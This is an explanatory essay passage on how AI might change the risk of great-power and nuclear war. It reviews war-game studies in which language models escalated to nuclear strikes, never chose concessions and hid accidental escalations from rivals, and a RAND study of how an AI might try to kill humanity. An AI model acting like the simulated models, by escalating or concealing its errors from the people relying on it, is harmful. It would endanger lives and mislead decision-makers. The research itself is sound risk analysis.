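Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in a game among eight invented countries. One model played all eight countries in each game. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

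A war game's design may affect its outcome as much as its players do. A policy brief on this experiment from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study, published before ChatGPT existed, which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to language models and to national-security experts. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended partly on their instructions. Asking a model to write out a discussion among the players gave different results from asking it to state what the team would do. The models also failed to reflect how a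 player's background and preferences affect decisions, so they were a poor substitute for real officials.

### What the 95% figure counts

The most famous experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

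The two countries, State Alpha and State Beta, loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear warheads and Beta had a much bigger army. On each turn, the two models moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Eight were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each action a score, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

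Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the crises and that nuclear signalling occurred in 95% of the games. Strikes and signalling are very different, but the confusion is understandable because the paper uses 95%, or 20 of the 21 games, for both. In one place, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could mean just announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another, it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets on or near the battlefield.

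The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high. It counts any game with an action that scored 450 (a single tactical strike) or more. But the actions that scored 850 and 950 were threats to destroy cities, so a game could count even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Payne says players made such threats three times before any nuclear use. Even if those were three separate games in which no weapon was ever used, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, would still have included a nuclear strike. Some of the strikes may also have been accidents, because the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

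All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring only three times. Gemini was the only model that chose it deliberately, which it did once. In the other two cases, the simulation escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2.

### How the models behaved under deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the models were told that the crisis would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory at that point would win.

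| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Games in which it reached 850 or more | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both accidents) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it reached the range of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that range in every game. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. Testing it only in games without a deadline would have made it look cautious.

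But Payne didn't test the same crises with and without a deadline, and some of the deadline games had much more alarming scenarios. In one, Payne told players that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In another, Payne told them that defeat would destroy the government and that "all options must be considered". These instructions may explain part of the change. However, nobody's survival was at stake in the fight over minerals, which suggests that deadlines also matter by themselves.

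Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions suggested considering it. A hotline for AI incidents would be of little use to a government that also kept accidental escalations from its rival.

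### How much of the escalation comes from the game?

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities gained little territory until a player had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the players a reason to use one. Escalation wore down both sides' armed forces, but the number of deaths did not affect the score.

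Fearon's two players can both gain by settling, because they avoid the losses of fighting. Payne's game doesn't allow this, since one side's gain in territory is always the other's loss. A model that never concedes in it may just be playing the game well. In a real crisis, settling can benefit both sides. In 1962, Khrushchev removed Soviet missiles from Cuba while Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey, and both countries were far better off than they would have been after a nuclear war.

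The models' explanations suggest that they treated the crisis as a game. Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, noting that "we are currently losing on the only victory metric (territory)". A real president would also worry about other things, such as whether the country's cities would survive.

The instructions also make some results less surprising. In every game where one country was rising and the other declining, the models' responses mentioned a closing window of opportunity. But their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so this result is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it may seem.

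The rules can't explain everything, because different models behaved very differently under them. In a crisis about whether allies would lose confidence in their protector, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude and Gemini played the same crisis, it escalated to a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a separate game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. It concludes that we don't know where AI escalation comes from.

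They also argue in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, that we should judge AI players against human players rather than perfection. People can escalate in games too. In 1983, senior American officials took part in a war game called Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people, but no such war followed in real life. Payne's experiment had no human players, so we can't know from it whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

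### Asking the same question again

Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight American and Chinese models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). They asked every question five times, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

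No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers to the escalation questions. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain why the results look so different.

Much of the gap arises because Payne's 95% is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues' 2% is a share of answers. Payne's models made 658 choices (two on each of 329 turns). He lists 28 choices of tactical nuclear use or above that came before the last turn of a game. Even if both players also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices.

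Even a small chance of nuclear use at each choice can add up to a large one over a whole game. The average game had about 31 choices. If each one carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. In a real crisis, the chance over the whole crisis matters, so a test based on single questions could make a model look safer than it is. But the choices in a crisis aren't independent, and one nuclear strike could lead to several more.

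The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommended one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 15% of the time on a question, asking five times gives a 56% chance of getting that answer at least once.

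Changing which country the models advised affected their answers more than changing the wording of the prompt. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at risk and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models.

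An earlier CSIS benchmark had a different result. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models in that test recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Both results can be right, because the earlier test covered foreign policy more broadly, but the difference shows that it is risky to call a model hawkish or dovish from one set of questions.

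Other experiments also found that results depend on the set-up. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the design of an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make. *The Prompt War* (2025) varied seven features of a possible military intervention and ran each version 100 times. Public support at home and a high chance of victory had the strongest effect in making a model favour intervention. A closing window of opportunity had no clear effect by itself, which is some evidence against the idea that models are naturally drawn to preventive war.

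In *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, Atalan and Reynolds want national-security agencies to tailor models to their own needs instead of relying on generic ones. Tailoring could make the models' advice more cautious, but because their behaviour is so easy to change, a belligerent government could also make it more aggressive.

### Would anyone follow the advice?

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control. The models would therefore affect the risk of war mainly through the people they advise.

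Some evidence suggests that people would resist. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of military decisions which found that people were too reluctant to trust algorithms, especially when an attack could kill many civilians. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning made them less reluctant and led them to evaluate its recommendations more carefully. If this reluctance grows with the number of lives at stake, people should be very reluctant to follow a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. Their reluctance is less help against mistakes like the one in the Chinese ship case, where the chatbot's guess reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report.

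A real emergency could also weaken this resistance. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* quotes Princeton researcher Tong Zhao, who thinks military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. This is worrying because a deadline also made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

People might escalate because of a rival's AI as well as their own, and contests between models can't measure that. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that CSIS ran in early 2023 for people with at least ten years of experience in national security. CSIS varied how much the participants knew about a rival great power's use of AI. This design is closer to the situation a real government would face than a contest between models is.

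We can't estimate war risk from any of these results without knowing how leaders respond to AI advice and what they would have done without it. Suppose that in a severe crisis, AI recommends a nuclear strike 2% of the time when the leader would not otherwise have ordered one, and the leader follows that advice one time in ten. AI then adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a strike. Over three such crises, it would add about 0.6 points, well below the 5 points that the worked example at the start assumed for AI's contribution to war. Replacing the 2% with Payne's 95% would raise the result to about 26 points, with the same assumption about how often leaders follow the advice.

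AI advice could also prevent strikes. If leaders without AI would order a strike in 1% of severe crises, and AI advice dissuaded them in a quarter of those, it would lower the chance of a strike by 0.25 percentage points per crisis, slightly more than the 0.2 points it added. We don't know which effect is larger. Jensen and colleagues call for researchers to test human experts on the same scenarios and to study how people use AI advice to make decisions. Until someone does, the games are more useful for finding conditions that make a model's advice dangerous, such as a deadline, than for estimating the chance of war.

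## How likely is a great-power war, and how much does AI add?

Researchers disagree about how likely a great-power war would be even without AI, mainly because they disagree about whether the great powers have avoided all-out war since 1945 through luck or because the danger has fallen.

### A safer world or a lucky one?

The historical average of two great-power wars per century works out to a 2% chance each year. If that rate never changed, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without such a war was 0.98^77, or about 21%. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a constant rate. The peace is also a little shorter if we count the Korean War, in which Chinese and American soldiers fought each other until 1953. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the same rate continues, the chance of at least one great-power war in the next 80 years is about 80%.

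The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war has not become less likely. Part of his case is that a few huge wars cause most of the deaths. In a standard dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers and the average war 334,000, because World War II alone killed almost 17 million. In Braumoeller's model, a new war starts somewhere about every two years and has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of killing as many soldiers as World War I. That would mean about 40 wars in the eighty years since World War II, with about a 67% chance (0.99^40) that none of them grew that large, so on this model the absence of a third world war was more likely than not.

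Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated in 2018 that the peace since World War II would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was a statistically significant trend. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied about 2,000 years of violent conflict and found that the worst war so far is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

The best-known case for a real decline in war is Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). People who share his view usually credit nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy. Deterrence is the most convincing of these for great powers. Democracies almost never fight each other, but the Soviet Union wasn't one, so democracy can't explain the Cold War peace. John Oneal and Bruce Russett estimated that going from very low to very high economic dependence cuts the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%,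 which is too little to explain such a long peace. Trade was also booming just before the First World War.

Braumoeller also found no steady long-run fall in how often states use force against each other, but his data may hide one. The dataset includes only 23 states in 1816, almost all European, while another includes 135. To qualify for the first, a state needed diplomatic missions with Britain and France. Europe was unusually peaceful just after the Napoleonic Wars, so comparing it with the whole world today could hide a real decline.

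Stephen Clare, who wrote both the Founders Pledge report and the 80,000 Hours profile, tried to weigh the two views in 2022. Leaving aside the length of the peace, he gave 65% to the view that the risk is still 2% a year and 35% to the view that it fell by four-fifths after World War II, to 0.4%. A 77-year peace has a 73% chance at the lower rate and a 21% chance at the higher one. This evidence is enough to reverse his weights, to 35% for constant risk and 65% for a decline. Then:

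chance of war in the next 77 years = 0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% ≈ 45%

Changing the starting weights makes only a moderate difference. Starting with 80% on constant risk would have given Clare 55%, and starting with 40% would have given 35%. The assumed size of the decline matters at least as much. If we assume the risk only halved after 1945, the same method gives about 65%.

### Clare's estimates

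The 45% comes from a model. In the same series of essays, Clare's overall best guesses for the period to 2100 were about 35% for a serious, direct conflict between great powers, about 10% for a war deadlier than World War II, and 0.1% to 1% for a war that could cause human extinction. So he thought most great-power wars would be less deadly than World War II.

The extinction figure is the least certain. Braumoeller's model gives any new war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, which adds up to about 1.5% over 50 wars. But an extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times larger than World War II, so the model extrapolates far beyond the data. Clare thinks 1.5% is too high.

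In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Counting from 2023, that implies a risk of about 1.5% a year, up from about 0.55% in his earlier estimate, which was 35% over a period almost three times as long. The profile takes rising tension and competition over AI into account, so AI may already explain part of the increase.

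### What forecasters expect

The forecasting site Metaculus combines probability estimates from the public. In September 2026, about 3,300 forecasters had answered its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and the combined forecast was 22%, up from 20% in March 2023. To count, a war has to kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's economic output or over half its population.

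Small differences in definition can matter a great deal. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked about a war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders. Metaculus resolved the question with a date in April 2024, probably because Ukraine, already at war with Russia, had joined the top ten, though few people would call it a great power. A similar question with a narrower definition had a median answer of April 2045, from only 19 forecasters.

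Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* quotes an Atlantic Council survey from February 2025, in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. Such results can sound more alarming than they are, because 40% is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability they gave it. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, none would have expected a war.

The best survey on nuclear war is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024). They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The experts differed even more among themselves than the two groups did from each other,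 with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

Only part of that 5% comes from great-power war. The typical expert put 20% to 25% of the risk on a war between Russia and NATO and 10% to 15% on one between China and the United States. Together these make up roughly 1.5 to 2 of the 5 percentage points. Most of the rest came from possible wars in Korea, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran, though a war in Korea could easily draw in the great powers.

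Even superforecasters may be unreliable on this subject. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, the median superforecaster in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 1% chance of a disaster with a far lower death threshold, over nearly the same period. The two groups were different, and the first answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but no one could consistently hold both views. Nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars, so we can't check which group was closer.

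### What changed in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. According to Perry World House, the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal helped prevent an extension. In March, France announced plans to enlarge its nuclear arsenal. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and in July China tested a missile over the Pacific.

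The end of New START probably affects how deadly a nuclear war would be more than how likely it is. The United States and Russia can now deploy as many warheads as they like. They also know less about each other's forces, which makes it easier to assume the worst. But Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, so some of the damage came earlier. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a third world war at 25% in June 2026, and their estimate fell slightly over the summer. They may have expected the treaty to lapse, or may think it did little to prevent war.

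### Forecasts that depend on AI

There are very few forecasts of how AI progress would change the chance of war. One is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, which stood at 10% in December 2024, with 37 forecasters and a range of 3% to 20%. By October 2025, it was at 8%.

It is hard to tell whether 8% is high or low because the question's wording leaves unclear which years it covers. A 22% chance of world war before 2050, spread evenly, is about 1.1% a year, or 5% over five years. If the 8% covers only the five years after AGI, forecasters expect the yearly risk to be about one and a half times as high as usual. But the phrase "will have been" could also include the years before AGI. If AGI arrives six years after the forecast, the window is 11 years and the usual rate would give about 11%, so 8% would mean that forecasters expect less danger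 than usual.

The question may also exclude a war or takeover that killed everyone, because *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* describes the series as asking what the world will look like "assuming that humans are not extinct".

Other forecasts cover AI and conflict separately. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked Metaculus's professional forecasters about both. The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would put neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, into its nuclear command system by 2028 and that the public would learn of it by 2038. They gave a 19% chance of an air or sea incident with military casualties between American and Chinese forces before 2028. They were not asked how much using neural networks in nuclear command would change the chance of such an incident.

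The survey by Williams and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how much AI adds to the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They asked how much a policy called "AI risk assessment" would reduce that risk. The median expert said by 20% and the median superforecaster by 7%. If the policy would remove all the danger that AI creates and have no other effect, the experts' answer implies that AI raises the risk to 1.25 times what it would otherwise be (1 divided by 0.8), and the superforecasters' answer implies about 1.08 times. The true multipliers could be higher, because the policy might remove only some of the danger, or lower, because governments willing to adopt it would probably be less likely to fight anyway.

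### What a multiplier would mean

Clare's original 35% for the 78 years to 2100 makes a useful baseline. If the risk is the same every year and AI multiplies it by *m* for 20 years, then

chance of war over those 20 years = 1 − 0.65^(20*m*/78)

Without any effect from AI, the chance is about 10.5%. If AI doubles the yearly risk, the chance rises to about 20%, so AI adds about 9 percentage points, just under half of the total. The table also shows the results for the higher baseline in Clare's later profile.

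| Effect of AI on the yearly risk | Chance of war over 20 years, from 0.55% a year | Added by AI | Chance of war over 20 years, from 1.5% a year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a fifth | 8.5% | −2 points | 21% | −5 points |
| None | 10.5% | 0 | 26% | 0 |
| Raises it by a quarter | 12.9% | 2 points | 31% | 5 points |
| Doubles it | 19.8% | 9 points | 45% | 19 points |
| Triples it | 28.2% | 18 points | 59% | 33 points |

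The baseline matters about as much as the multiplier. The right-hand side probably exaggerates AI's effect, because Clare's later estimate already allows for AI and applying the multiplier to it counts some of the danger twice.

The extra risk could also be concentrated in a few years. If AI made the yearly risk five times as high for five years and had no effect in the other 15, the total would be the same as if it had doubled the risk for all 20. A short, frightening period just before one country pulls ahead could matter as much as decades of slightly worse relations.

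### Reasons to expect more war, or less

Fear of a rival's growing power, vulnerable nuclear forces and automated escalation could all push the multiplier above one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AGI could spread deception and propaganda widely, which would make leaders more likely to misjudge their chances of winning.

By a rough estimate, even if AI made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan much more likely, the total risk of nuclear catastrophe might rise by only about a fifth. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25% chance that China would invade by 2030 and thought that an invasion would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe from 5% to about 11.5%. These figures imply a risk of about 2.8% without an invasion. If competition over AI chips raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 35%, the overall nuclear risk would be 0.35 ×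 11.5% + 0.65 × 2.8%, or about 5.9%. This treats the invasion as the cause of the extra risk, which the respondents may not have meant, since an invasion would also be a sign that relations were already terrible.

The same experts were less worried about missile submarines becoming easier to detect. The median respondent would not change their forecast if this happened. Many thought it would matter, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

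AI could also lead to a great-power war through smaller ones. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out that research on AI and war has focused almost entirely on great powers. They examine whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could draw the great powers in, and find that the same few factors, such as bad information and shorter decision times, recur across pathways to catastrophe. This is a reason not to multiply the effects of separate mechanisms. Three mechanisms that each raise the risk by 30% would more than double it if they were independent. If all three work by giving leaders less time to think, the combined increase could be much closer to 30%.

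There are also reasons to expect a multiplier close to one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that governments are unlikely to start a preventive war over AI, because they are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because AI research looks too harmless to justify attacking a nuclear-armed rival. The first reason may be weakening, since the American and Chinese governments now plan to hold talks about AI's risks.

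AI could even make war less likely, partly by making some nuclear forces easier to hide. Forecasters working with Wehsener and colleagues noted that nobody dies when a country shoots down a drone, and that better long-distance monitoring could let rival forces stay further apart. AI also gives rivals something new to negotiate about. According to Perry World House, concern about military AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risks while traditional arms control has stalled.

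Williams and colleagues asked about a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear states talk during a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, slightly more than the AI policy would. If fear of AI persuaded governments to build such a network, the network might offset a good part of the danger AI creates. But the experts gave it only a 15% chance of being built, and the channel the United States and China are planning is much narrower.

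### How big would the effect have to be?

The worked example at the start assumed that AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a great-power nuclear war. The next table shows by what factor AI would have to multiply the risk in each forecast to add those 5 points.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Added if AI doubles the risk | Multiplier needed to add 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | Serious great-power conflict within 20 years | 10.5% | 9.4 points | 1.5 |
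| Clare | War deadlier than World War II within 20 years | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 3.0 |
| Experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 4.8 points | 2.1 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 1.0 point | 6.2 |
| Experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 3.3 points | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 1.8% | 1.8 points | 3.8 |

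The 2022 forecasts are the closest match to the worked example, in which the war kills a billion people. AI would have to multiply the risk by about 2.5 on the experts' figures and almost 4 on the superforecasters'. The multipliers would have to be higher for great-power war alone, because the forecasts also include wars between other nuclear states.

Such a large effect is possible, particularly if AI advances very quickly, but the little survey evidence we have suggests a smaller one. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought the AI policy would lower the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and the median superforecaster by 0.04 points. Those answers date from 2024, though, and a policy of assessing risks would probably do little about a government terrified of losing the race to superintelligence.

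## Is nuclear war recoverable in a way that an AI takeover is not?

Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave about a billion people alive, and their descendants might rebuild most of what was lost. People who lost control of the future to a superintelligence might never regain it. People often rank takeover above war for this reason, but the argument depends on what a war would do and whether a takeover would last.

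### Hunger could kill more people than the bombs

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* cites a count of about 12,500 in 2023, of which Russia had 5,889 and the United States 5,244.

Bombs would set cities on fire, and the smoke would contain soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain would soon wash out soot that stayed low, but soot that reached the stratosphere, above the weather, could stay there for years and spread around the world. The ground would get colder and darker, an effect called nuclear winter, and crops would fail far from the fighting.

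Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how six possible wars would affect the world's food supply.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
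| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the size of the bombs varies by row. The last row covers a war between the United States and Russia that also hits China, Japan and western Europe. In that war, hunger would kill about 15 times as many people as the explosions, and crops would provide about 90% fewer calories in the worst years. Even the smallest war would cut calories from crops by 7%, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961.

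These numbers assume that countries stop trading food, that each country feeds as many of its own people as it can, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If countries instead shared all their food equally, people ate all the crops now fed to animals, and households wasted nothing, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Many of the deaths in the first five rows would therefore depend on what governments did after the war. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food for everyone, however it was shared.

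### How much soot would there be?

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, reviews existing research and does no modelling of its own. The committee proposed that future studies look at wars with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

The largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled uses more than twice as many warheads as the committee's largest. If soot rose in proportion to warheads, the committee's 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, a sceptical essay by a contractor for a charity that works on food after disasters, uses Xia and colleagues' data to estimate that famine would become unavoidable at about 84 million tonnes, assuming food was shared perfectly. The committee's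 largest war might therefore leave enough food for everyone, although governments that had just fought a nuclear war would be very unlikely to share it perfectly. The proportional rule is crude, because attackers might burn the most flammable cities first, or aim many of their warheads at missile silos in the countryside.

The National Academies committee found large gaps in what scientists know about the fires. Modern cities contain different materials from cities that burned in the past, and nobody knows how well their rubble would burn. Rain might remove much of the soot before it reached the stratosphere. The committee did not consider radioactive fallout, which would add to the deaths.

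Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect much less soot than Xia and colleagues do. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* finds that, after some adjustments, the two camps' estimates of soot per kiloton of explosive power differ by a factor of almost 70. Dividing 150 million tonnes by 70 leaves about 2 million, less than half the soot in Xia and colleagues' smallest war.

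Recent wildfires support part of the case for nuclear winter. Sunlight heated the smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, and it rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest nuclear war modelled, and forests burn differently from cities.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually expected severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have usually doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down a danger that makes nuclear weapons less usable. That is a good reason to want independent research, but it doesn't show which side is right, and Ross accepts that the laboratories' criticisms are sometimes fair.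 He expects a United Nations panel to publish its own study in 2027.

The answer greatly affects war's share of the expected deaths from AI. The worked example at the start assumed that a war would kill 1 billion people, which made war's share 24%. If there were no nuclear winter and the war caused only the 360 million direct deaths in the last row, its share would fall to about 10%. If the war killed 5 billion people, its share would rise to about 61%.

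The prospect of nuclear winter might also make war less likely. Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that even a successful first strike would endanger the country that launched it, because smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's harvests. Leaders who believed this would be much less tempted to launch a disarming strike, even if AI could find every enemy missile. But leaders might not believe it if they listened to the weapons laboratories.

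### Would enough people survive?

Even in the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, between 1 billion and 1.4 billion people survive, depending on whether the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths includes people killed directly. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how civilisation might recover from a collapse, thought that a war leaving only 800 million survivors, widespread destruction and a nuclear winter was very unlikely to lead directly to human extinction within about a generation. She still thought extinction fairly unlikely with 800,000 survivors.

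Survivors would first eat the food in shops and warehouses, which could give them time to learn to farm and fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and the climate would recover after about a decade. People without the right local knowledge can starve in places where others live well. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. But extinction would require nearly every group on Earth to fail in this way.

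Rodriguez makes the point with a deliberately pessimistic calculation in which only 8 million people survive, in separate groups that each have an independent 99% chance of dying out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The bigger groups look more vulnerable only because the example gives them the same 99% chance of dying out. Rodriguez doesn't find that plausible for a group of a million people. She estimates that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, so one surviving group would be enough.

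As with the ten submarines, the result depends on the groups failing independently. If something had a 5% chance of killing all of them, such as a new disease spread by travellers, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she based part of it on popular books and interviews. Still, she would have to be very wrong for extinction to become likely, since she thinks the chance of extinction reaches 50% only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

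A RAND team reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons when it studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and even fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

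The RAND team was more worried about other methods. It thought AI could probably combine several pathogens to kill nearly everyone they reached, though the AI would still have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. AI could also arrange the secret production of a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases, enough to make the whole planet too hot for people. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

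### One chance in 170 billion?

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* gives one of the lowest estimates of the chance that nuclear war causes extinction, about 6 in a trillion per year. It multiplies a 1.31% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that the world would then have too little food, and a 1 in a million chance that the shortage would lead to extinction. The result is about 1 in 2 billion, which the paper then combines with an even lower figure, based on the size of past wars, by taking their geometric mean. A tiny number pulls a geometric mean down much further than it pulls down an ordinary average.

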